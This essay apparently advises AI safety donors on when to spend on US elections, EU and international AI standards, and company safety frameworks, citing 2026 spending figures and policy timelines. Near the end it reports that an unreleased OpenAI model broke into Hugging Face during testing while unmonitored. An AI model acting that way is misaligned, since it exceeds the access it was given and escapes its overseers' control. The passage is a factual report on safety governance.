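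Much of the money set aside for AI safety can't go to campaigns. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* explains that the law bars charities that can receive tax-deductible donations from supporting or opposing candidates. The ban also covers donor-advised funds, because they belong to charities. Private foundations must pay tax on any spending to influence a particular election, according to the IRS's *Influencing elections and carrying on voter registration drives*. Advocacy organisations that can't offer donors a tax deduction may do some campaign work, but the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* notes that they can owe tax on it. Foreign nationals can't give to campaigns unless they are permanent residents, which excludes some AI company staff and many donors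 abroad.

A saver can lose the option of funding elections without noticing. For example, someone who puts AI shares in a donor-advised fund in 2026 cannot use that money to help a candidate in 2028.

### What AI groups spent in 2026

AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million in 2026, of which $27.9 million came from groups close to the industry and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. Gage took these figures from Transformer's campaign finance tracker on November 6. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that a tracker run by the writer Molly White had a higher total, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

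Gage's figure for industry spending is probably somewhat low. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put the largest industry network's spending at $28.4 million three weeks before the election, more than Gage counts for the whole industry side afterwards. The totals for one South Carolina candidate also differ, at $3.2 million in FEC records and $4.8 million in press reports. But even if the entire $6.7 million difference between the two trackers was industry spending, the industry's opponents still spent more.

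Both counts predate the fuller reports that committees had to file by December 3. Those filings show that the AI money was small compared with ordinary party money. According to Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026), President Trump's super PAC alone spent $471 million. That is about six and a half times as much as all the AI groups in Gage's count spent, and Republicans still lost badly.

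| Network | Main donors | What it wants | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Light regulation, with one federal law overriding the states | Lost the three competitive races it had picked; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and some of its researchers | Binding rules for the most advanced AI, backed by both parties | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
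| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | To make AI money a liability for candidates who take it | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | To make Democrats the party that stands up to AI companies | All six of its targets lost |

Gage calls the last two networks populist, because they worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. Leading the Future's supporters believe that AI will bring abundance and that regulation would protect established companies and help China.

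Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections. Such a condition limits campaign spending less than it appears to, because money for an organisation's other work frees its other donors' gifts for campaigns.

What groups raise is a poor guide to what they spend on candidates. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million by April. By October they had spent $28.4 million and had just over $20 million left. Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and the network reported no new donations in the third quarter. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation*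 (2026) counts over $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors before the election, more than twice the spending on candidates that either tracker found.

Most of the early money went to primaries. Sledge counts $50.7 million in primary spending by the two largest networks, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent roughly twice as much supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. The industry's most expensive campaign removed a prominent opponent but gained the industry little on policy, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed aggressive federal regulation of AI companies.

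After that race, the networks became more cautious. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

### What the money caused

The populist groups won all eleven times they targeted a candidate, but this record contains fewer than eleven separate results. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so ten candidates lost. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The same national swing affected all nine, so their defeats are closer to one piece of evidence than to nine. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a California Democrat, so the swing can't explain his defeat.

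Public First allows a slightly better comparison, because it supported candidates of both parties for the same reason. Gage lists four Democrats and five Republicans. All the Democrats won, but the only Republican who won was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. If the money had been decisive, the two groups should have done about equally well. One of the Republicans lost in Florida to a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, so the industry's win there was also in line with the swing to the Democrats.

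Advertisements funded by AI super PACs were often not about AI. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Trump's movement, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements could help candidates win and make them grateful, but they don't show what voters think of AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that fewer than 0.5% of voters in one October poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue.

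Experiments are better evidence than win rates. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact with nine of their own. In such experiments, a campaign contacts some voters chosen at random and leaves others alone, and researchers compare how the two groups vote. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact long before the election changed some minds, but the effect faded by election day. Campaigns also had some success when they faced an opponent with unusually unpopular positions and worked unusually hard to find voters who might switch.

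Most of these experiments tested visits, calls and mail, while AI super PACs mainly buy advertising. A 2022 study by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared television advertising with election results from 2000 to 2018. It found that advertising moved votes, and by much more in lesser-known races than in presidential ones. A donor should expect a small but probably nonzero effect in a typical congressional race.

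Even a small effect can matter if the race is close. Suppose forecasters expect a tie, with a typical error of five percentage points in the final margin, and advertising moves the margin by half a point. The candidate's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 54%. If a national swing has put the candidate eight points behind, the same advertising raises the chance from 5.5% to about 6.7%. The advertising moves as many votes in both cases, but in the second it adds less than a third as much to the chance of winning. Nobody knows the size of the swing when a campaign starts, so a donor can fund a race that looks close in spring and find by autumn that it was hopeless.

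Campaign money should have more effect in primaries than in general elections, because primary voters can't choose by party. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns persuaded people in primaries and ballot measures. Low turnout can also help organised groups. The political scientist Sarah Anzia found that school districts that voted on separate dates from national elections paid experienced teachers over 3% more than districts that voted on the same dates. Few people turn out on the separate dates, but teachers' unions could get their members to vote. AI safety donors don't have a similar bloc of voters, so their advantage in such elections may be smaller. The Bores race also suggests that spending by both sides can largely cancel out, even in a primary.

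A group that helps a newcomer win an open primary may gain an ally for a decade, because House members who run again usually win more than 90% of the time. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, was elected in 2026 to represent San Francisco in Congress. In October, Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting him. The seat is safely Democratic, so the national swing probably didn't decide the result, but Wiener was already a well-known state senator and might have won without the $3 million.

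### Influence through fear and reassurance

Super PACs can influence legislators without changing any election result. A senator who believes that a vote for strict AI rules will bring $10 million of hostile advertising may quietly drop the idea before any of that money is spent. Comparing election winners with losers will not reveal this effect.

The AI industry copied this method from cryptocurrency companies. The main crypto super PAC, Fairshake, took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and Congress passed a law favourable to part of the crypto industry the next year. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, argues that much of these groups' power in Congress came from legislators' fear of their dominance, and that this dominance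 has shrunk considerably.

White also shows how a group can exaggerate its strength. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, or 56%. Legislators who see only the 92% figure will overestimate the threat the group poses, so a group that works by intimidation can benefit from giving $50,000 to a candidate who is sure to win. The groups also hope that grateful winners will listen to them. Leading the Future's late spending included $200,000 for Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored a bill to require a kill switch in AI systems.

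Experimental evidence suggests that campaign donations help people get a hearing. In a 2016 study by Kalla and Broockman, a political organisation requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. All the people attending had donated to campaigns, but the organisation revealed this only to some offices, chosen at random. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to attend. The experiment measured access, not votes, but a governance group with a draft to explain needs access.

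Safety groups can reassure legislators instead of threatening them. A state legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act might focus on the $8 million of attacks Bores faced before losing, or on the roughly $15 million of support he received. The lesson legislators draw depends partly on whether the supporters will help again next time. Attacks can also strengthen the other side. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, and its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against industry spending (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

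This kind of influence slightly favours saving, because a reserve can deter or reassure legislators before anyone spends it. Candidates in 2028 still have reason to fear Leading the Future's remaining $20 million. But the money has to be held where legislators can see it and believe it will be spent. A donor's private plan to spend in 2028 won't reassure anyone, and Brockman's withdrawal shows why candidates might discount even a public promise.

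### What missing an election costs

All the main groups expect to campaign again in 2028. Leading the Future described its work as spanning several elections, and Public First claimed it had shown its strength. Hashim expects the industry's donors to regroup around a more partisan plan. Trahan expects presidential candidates to present their own AI programmes, and points out that the winner will inherit whatever Congress has or hasn't built by then.

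Much more money could be available for the 2028 elections, because most Anthropic shareholders should be able to sell freely more than a year before the general election. If safety donors spent 1% of a $100 billion pool, they would spend $1 billion, almost 14 times what all AI super PACs spent in 2026. The law bars donors from spending on elections whatever part of the pool they have already put into charitable funds. An extra dollar will also probably buy less influence in 2028 than it did in 2026.

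Elections recur, so the cost of missing one depends on who will be in office when AI development reaches its decisive period.

| Decisive period | Officials in office | Last regular election that chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the end of 2028 | The current president and the House elected in 2026 | November 2026, already past |
| 2029–2030 | The president and House elected in 2028 | November 2028 |
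| 2031–2032 | The president elected in 2028 and the House elected in 2030 | November 2028 for the president, November 2030 for the House |
| 2033–2034 | The president and House elected in 2032 | November 2032 |

Some people inside the industry expect the earliest of these periods. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help, was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. For a donor who agrees and thinks the outcome will be settled soon afterwards, federal elections have lost most of their value, and it would be better to fund lobbying of the Congress that sits from January.

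Donors with somewhat longer forecasts face a harder choice between 2028 and 2032. Suppose a donor sees a 60% chance that the decisive period falls in the next presidential term and a 40% chance that it comes later. Suppose also that influence gained in 2028 keeps half its value if the period comes later, because some allies and laws will still be in place. The expected value of a dollar's worth of influence is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if gained in 2028 and 0.4 if gained in 2032, so waiting halves it.

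Savings that double every three years grow 2.52-fold between 2028 and 2032. If the price of influence rises by half with each two-year election cycle, it grows 2.25-fold over the same period. If influence in 2032 is also worth half as much as in 2028, waiting achieves 0.5 × 2.52 ÷ 2.25 = 0.56 times as much as spending in 2028. AI that halved the cost of campaigning would raise this to 1.12 and narrowly favour waiting, but only if rivals didn't benefit from the same cheap labour. Longer timelines favour waiting more reliably. If the donor sees only a 20% chance that the next term will be decisive, influence is worth 0.6 in 2028 and 0.8 in 2032, so waiting achieves about 1.5 times as much as spending in 2028, even without help from AI.

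In December 2026, a donor planning to spend on the 2028 elections can keep most of that budget invested until 2028, because the effects of early advertising fade. But a fund that fell as far as chip shares did this autumn might not recover before the election on November 7, 2028, so the money should move into safer assets well before then. Some work has to start in 2027, when people decide whether to run and presidential candidates hire the advisers who will write their AI policies.

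## Technical standards and codes of practice

Elected politicians rarely write the technical detail of the laws they pass. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to its risks, requires companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, to manage those risks. It leaves much of the method to technical standards, which are documents that set out an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a medical device or securing a wireless network. Committees of outside experts write these standards, and many of the experts work for the companies that will have to follow them.

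Companies can usually ignore a standard, but they have a strong reason to follow a harmonised one, which is written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a product that follows it complies with the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. Companies that want legal safety will do what the standard requires and often no more, so its wording can matter as much as that of the Act.

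### From proposal to review

The international bodies ISO and IEC and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, follow roughly the same steps. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI. The table gives ISO's usual times.

| Stage | What happens | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote for about 12 weeks on whether to start, and several must promise experts | Members, who settle the scope |
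| Working drafts | A small group of experts writes the text | The experts in the group |
| Committee draft | The whole committee comments until it broadly agrees | Experts whom national bodies have appointed |
| Enquiry | National bodies publish the draft, collect comments and vote, over about 12 weeks | Anyone in a member country can comment |
| Final vote | Members vote yes or no over about eight weeks | Almost nobody, since only editorial corrections remain |
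| Publication | The standard goes on sale, and the Commission checks a harmonised one before listing it | Nobody |
| Review | Members vote at least every five years to keep, revise or withdraw the standard | Members, then outsiders at the next enquiry |

The Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would cut this to four years and strengthen the duty to include civil society, academics and small companies. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree to the law, so donors can also try to influence who gets onto future committees.

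### What a seat costs

Experts join the European committee by applying through a national standards body. Some of these bodies charge a yearly fee and others, including BSI, don't, but the expert's time costs far more than the fees. If an expert costs an employer $200,000 a year, spends two days a week on one standard, and needs $15,000 a year for travel, taking part costs $95,000 a year, or $285,000 over a three-year project.

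A seat on a standards committee lets its holder help draft a standard, but countries vote on it. In a January 2026 presentation, the European trade-union confederation ETUC (2026) complained that only professional standardisers can afford to take part, and that it didn't have 34 experts, one for each national member of CEN and CENELEC. At $95,000 each, 34 experts would cost about $3.2 million a year. ETUC also has a formal right to give its opinion on a standard, but it thought this did little more than put its position on record.

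Donors with billions can easily afford $3.2 million, but finding suitable people is harder than paying them. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that Commission officials blamed delays to AI standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The officials spoke at a meeting with about 200 registered participants, so ten more experts would have increased attendance by 5%. A few nonprofits already take part in standards work, including SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks and sent people to join national delegations.

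People without a committee seat have to wait for the public enquiry to comment, and its dates vary by country. Finland took comments on the European draft standard for AI risk management from May 10 to July 9, 2026, according to SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026). The German body, DIN (2026), took comments on the same draft from September 11 to November 11 and sold copies from €173.40. Comments are most useful when they propose replacement wording, because the committee can then accept them without writing anything new.

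In October 2025, the board that oversees the European committee weakened the enquiry stage for AI standards. If countries approve a draft at the enquiry, the committee may now publish it without a final vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee will then address the enquiry comments in the next version. An outsider may therefore submit a good comment on time without changing the first edition. The board also asked for small drafting groups to finish the texts. These groups were to be made up of experts who were already active, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the changes could undermine consensus.

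Outsiders also find it hard to follow the drafting because the committee shares its minutes only with participants. A nonprofit complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman. In a decision of November 25, the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

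### High-risk systems in Europe

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a committee founded in 2021, is writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act and has finished one, EN 18286. It sets out how providers of high-risk AI should run a quality management system, the procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its products. The draft entered its enquiry on October 30, 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to July 12, 2026 and its legal effect to October 14. Even the fastest of these standards therefore took more than eight months from the start of its enquiry to adoption.

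The risk management standard is further behind, with publication planned for March 30, 2027 (iTeh Standards, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The draft text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A donor who wants a fixed limit on risk would probably have to seek it in the next edition, since few newcomers could learn the subject and join a national committee by March.

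These standards cover harm that particular products could do to health, safety and fundamental rights. A different part of the Act is more relevant to donors who worry mainly about catastrophe from the most capable models.

### The code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots. These rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Companies can follow a code of practice instead.

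Independent experts wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The experts had the final say on the wording and countries didn't vote on it, which is partly why the code took months instead of years. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, under which companies write safety frameworks. Following the code doesn't give a company the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard does.

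People are still working out what parts of the code mean. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from late October, turns a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing the most serious risks, into priorities and a detailed checklist. Enforcement is also at an early stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Researchers can therefore influence what companies have to do without changing the code's wording, and AI may be able to do much of this legal analysis.

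The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, so the first review should come by about August 2027. Harmonised standards requested in 2027 would arrive in 2031 if they took four years, as the Commission hopes, or in 2033 if they took as long as the present average. For a donor who expects the outcome to be settled by 2030, the code is probably the text that matters.

### International and American texts

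ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and covers how organisations should manage their use and development of AI. Auditors certify companies against it, and its first regular review is due in 2028. In April 2026, ISO listed a proposed standard on describing AI systems, with a 36-month timetable that would lead to publication in about 2029 (ISO, 2026). Someone who saves money to buy AI labour that year would be too late to contribute to the drafting.

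The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes voluntary guidance. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after workshops and public drafts. Anyone can comment on such drafts for free, and NIST staff decide what to change. Voluntary guidance can later gain legal weight. A 2025 Texas law, for example, gives companies a defence if they substantially follow a recognised framework such as NIST's.

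NIST committed to a formal review of its AI Risk Management Framework by 2028, but politicians can intervene sooner. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST guidance may not outlast the president who supported it, just as Biden's executive order did not.

| Text | Position in December 2026 | Next chance to change it |
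|---|---|---|
| EU quality management standard | In legal effect since October 14 | The next edition, which has no date |
| EU risk management standard | German comment period closed on November 11 | Work inside the committee before March 30, 2027, then the next edition |
| Other EU standards for high-risk AI | Still in development | The enquiry on each draft, or the next edition if that has passed |
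| EU code of practice | In use, with enforcement since August | Review by about August 2027 |
| EU standards for general-purpose models | Not yet requested | After a Commission request, which has no date |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | Review in 2028 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published in 2023 | Formal review by 2028, or sooner by political order |

### Whether first texts last

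People who say that early standards are permanent often cite the typewriter keyboard, whose history the economic historian Paul David told in a 1985 article, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners arranged the letters around 1870, partly to stop the metal typebars jamming. The layout then benefited from increasing returns, because typists learned it, offices bought the machines typists could use, and new typists had even more reason to learn it. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout that was supposed to be much faster. Offices kept QWERTY even though, according to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that the gain in speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days.

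Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis concluded in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was no good evidence that the world had settled on an inferior keyboard. They found that the Navy study was badly designed and that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his layout and was the Navy's expert on such studies, had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 government test, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. With further practice they improved less than typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

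Both sides accept that the first successful layout lasted. They disagree about whether this did any harm, and Liebowitz and Margolis have the better evidence. Their reply also suggests that a really bad standard would not last, because someone could profit by replacing it. This is less reassuring for safety standards, because an office that buys a slow keyboard is the one slowed down, while much of the harm from a weak AI standard would fall on people who had no part in choosing it.

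The computer security standard SHA-1 is a clearer case of a standard that stayed in use long after its weaknesses were known. SHA-1, which NIST published in 1995, turns any file into a short fingerprint that software can use to check whether someone has altered the file. NIST published a stronger family of methods in 2001. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed that two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint would be much easier to find than its designers had intended, and in 2017 another team produced such a pair. NIST announced SHA-1's retirement only in 2022 and gave users until the end of 2030, 25 years after Wang's result. The most exposed uses ended sooner, because a handful of browser companies could make everyone else switch. The main browsers stopped trusting websites that relied on SHA-1 in 2017.

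SHA-1 lasted partly because computers have to use the same method to check each other's files. Companies don't need identical risk procedures to do business, so AI management standards should be easier to replace. The closest precedent is probably ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. ISO published it in 1987 and released new editions in 1994, 2000, 2008 and 2015, or one every seven years on average. The 2000 edition reorganised it thoroughly. Early wording in this kind of standard changes, but too slowly for a donor who cares mainly about the next five years.

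ISO/IEC 42001 came out well before EN 18286 and could have become the European standard for quality management. But it didn't cover everything the AI Act required, so JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

### Delays to the AI Act

In May 2023 the Commission asked for the high-risk standards by April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and the next one the Commission set, which was August 2025 according to the European Parliament and August 2026 according to slides that the committee showed the Council of the EU.

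The EU then amended the law. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most high-risk rules were due to apply. It delayed the rules for uses such as hiring and law enforcement from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in products that have their own safety laws from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

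The delay raised costs for donors who had paid for early work. At $95,000 a year, a seat would have cost about $190,000 from the Commission's request to the first deadline. Keeping it until the planned publication of the risk management standard would cost about $364,000, and the high-risk rules would not apply to companies for another eight months. ETUC also reported that the committee had set aside early contributions to a catalogue of risks so that it could finish the main standard faster. The board postponed new projects that the Commission hadn't requested.

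Donors who had missed the first deadline gained from the same delay. German commenters could still respond to the risk management draft more than 18 months after its original due date. The drafters of the cybersecurity standard had to rewrite it thoroughly after Commission officials found that it didn't yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard. But the extra time mostly helped people who already had committee seats. Newcomers could comment at the enquiry, but the fast track may defer their comments to the next edition.

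### How much leverage publication removes

The leverage that survives missing an edition is the chance that a new one takes effect soon enough, multiplied by the share of the old text open to change by then. The table estimates this for a three-year wait, with middle values in brackets, using inputs that are judgments. JTC 21 has promised to start on new editions immediately, but has missed every deadline so far. SC 42 amended its 2022 terminology standard about three years later to cover generative AI, so a quick change is possible there, though ISO 9001 suggests this is unusual.

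| Text | Chance of a new edition within three years | Share of choices still open | Leverage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 60%–90% (75%) | 50%–80% (65%) | 28%–70% (51%) |
| EU harmonised standard | 40%–70% (55%) | 40%–70% (55%) | 51%–84% (70%) |
| ISO/IEC management standard | 10%–30% (20%) | 50%–80% (65%) | 76%–95% (87%) |

A reasonable range for the loss is therefore 50% to 90%. If savings double in three years, the break-even rule favors spending before publication when the loss exceeds 55% for work that people do almost entirely themselves, or 75% for work that AI could do half of. At the middle values, a donor should pay for seats on the European committee before an edition comes out, but can save the money for background analysis. For the code, the loss is close to the threshold even for work that depends on people. If companies send twice as many experts once the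 rules apply, influence may cost twice as much, and spending early would be better for all three texts.

Donors can no longer influence an edition that has already been published, so it gives them no reason to hurry. A donor interested in ISO/IEC 42001 can wait for the 2028 review, provided that experts are in place by then. The review of the code of practice is more urgent, because anyone who hopes to influence it in the summer of 2027 needs to hire people in the next few months.

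## Safety norms inside AI companies

Some AI companies published safety frameworks before the EU code of practice or any law called for them. A donor can learn from the history of these frameworks how a voluntary practice becomes a rule, and how much of it companies retract in the process.

### From one company's policy to a legal duty

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic made if-then promises, such as introducing stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined the first levels of safeguards in detail and left the higher ones largely blank until it knew more about what the models that needed them could do. The company hoped that the policy would discipline its own conduct, that rivals would copy it, and that it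 might eventually inform laws.

Outsiders did much to shape these safety policies. METR, then a nonprofit's project called ARC Evals, developed the idea and advised Anthropic on its policy. RAND, a research institute, later published a scale of five security levels for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and companies used the scale in their frameworks. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

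The cost of this early work is hard to estimate, but it was low by today's standards. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding programme run by TED, committed about $17 million to METR. That is less than 2% of what AI safety nonprofits now spend in a year, and it paid for much more than advice on frameworks.

OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way such practices spread. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in that practice.

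Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that candidates will praise whatever Anthropic is proud of to get hired, which would mislead its rivals. The more serious objection is that the method works best for a leading company, and by staying in the lead, Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race to build powerful AI.

Governments then turned the practice into a shared promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits set out in their frameworks. Four more companies signed later. METR eventually counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories (60%). That is a fairly good result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, although several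 companies published only in the last days before the Paris summit.

California, New York and the EU have since written frameworks into their rules, and California's law came only two years after Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. Companies covered by these rules can still weaken their commitments, but they can't quietly stop publishing frameworks.

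### What companies took back

Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026. The October 2024 version extended the interval between tests from three months to six, according to the company's revision history (Anthropic, 2026). At the time, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter safeguards, it decided that its security didn't have to withstand sophisticated insiders.

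The February 2026 rewrite went much further. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The new version dropped that commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that Anthropic turned some safeguards for future models, including the fourth of RAND's five security levels, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

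Anthropic gave three reasons. The most demanding safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, governments had been slow to act, and the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended.

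In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some stopped believing any AI company's safety promises. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and earlier versions said it might do so if rivals made no similar promises. But many people had thought the commitment to pause was unconditional, and Anthropic had done too little to correct them.

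The rewrite strengthened other parts of the policy. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outside experts review it. In April it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. It has also given employees more ways to report suspected violations.

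Anthropic also replaced some binding commitments with public goals, and it has met at least one of those goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it would meet this goal, which suggests that the goal was not an easy one.

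OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only if overall risk didn't increase, according to The Decoder.

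Google DeepMind had made a similar change two months earlier. In its second framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. The third, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation as a risk and gave more attention to models that might resist human control. All three companies had made some of their safeguards depend on their rivals, so none of them has to act if each waits for the others.

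| Promise | Made | What happened | Months unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | Dropped in February 2026 | 29 |
| Anthropic: test every three months | September 2023 | Extended to six months in October 2024 | 13 |
| Anthropic: stricter safeguards against biological misuse | September 2023 | Applied since May 2025 | 38 so far |
| Anthropic: publish a framework | September 2023 | Now also a legal duty | 38 so far |
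| OpenAI: test fine-tuned models | December 2023 | Dropped in April 2025 | 16 |
| Google DeepMind: match safeguards to a model's abilities | May 2024 | Made partly dependent on rivals in February 2025 | 9 |

Counting each promise until it was weakened or until now, these six promises were in force for about 12 years in total. Companies weakened four of them, or one for every three years in force. At that rate, a promise has a 37% chance of lasting three years unchanged. The true chance is probably higher, because people notice dropped promises more than kept ones, and even a weakened promise may still be worth something. A reasonable range for the share of a promise's value that survives three years is 35% to 70%, with a middle value of 50%.

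Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise, to pause, before it reached the levels where that promise would have been hardest to keep. The two promises it kept were easier to meet, and one of them became law. A donor who persuades a company to make a demanding promise in 2026 therefore shouldn't count on it in 2029 unless a legislature has adopted it by then.

### Pauses that no promise required

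Companies slowed down in 2026, even though they had loosened their promises. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company had strengthened its safeguards because of a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online, and early evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company then paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold, and began rewriting its framework. It also made close monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing.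 On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for the model's release.

Most of the framework dated from December 2023, so a threshold that OpenAI wrote more than two and a half years earlier still influenced what it did. This is probably the best evidence that an early norm can last. But the same episode shows that a framework achieves little if staff don't apply it to the model they are working on.

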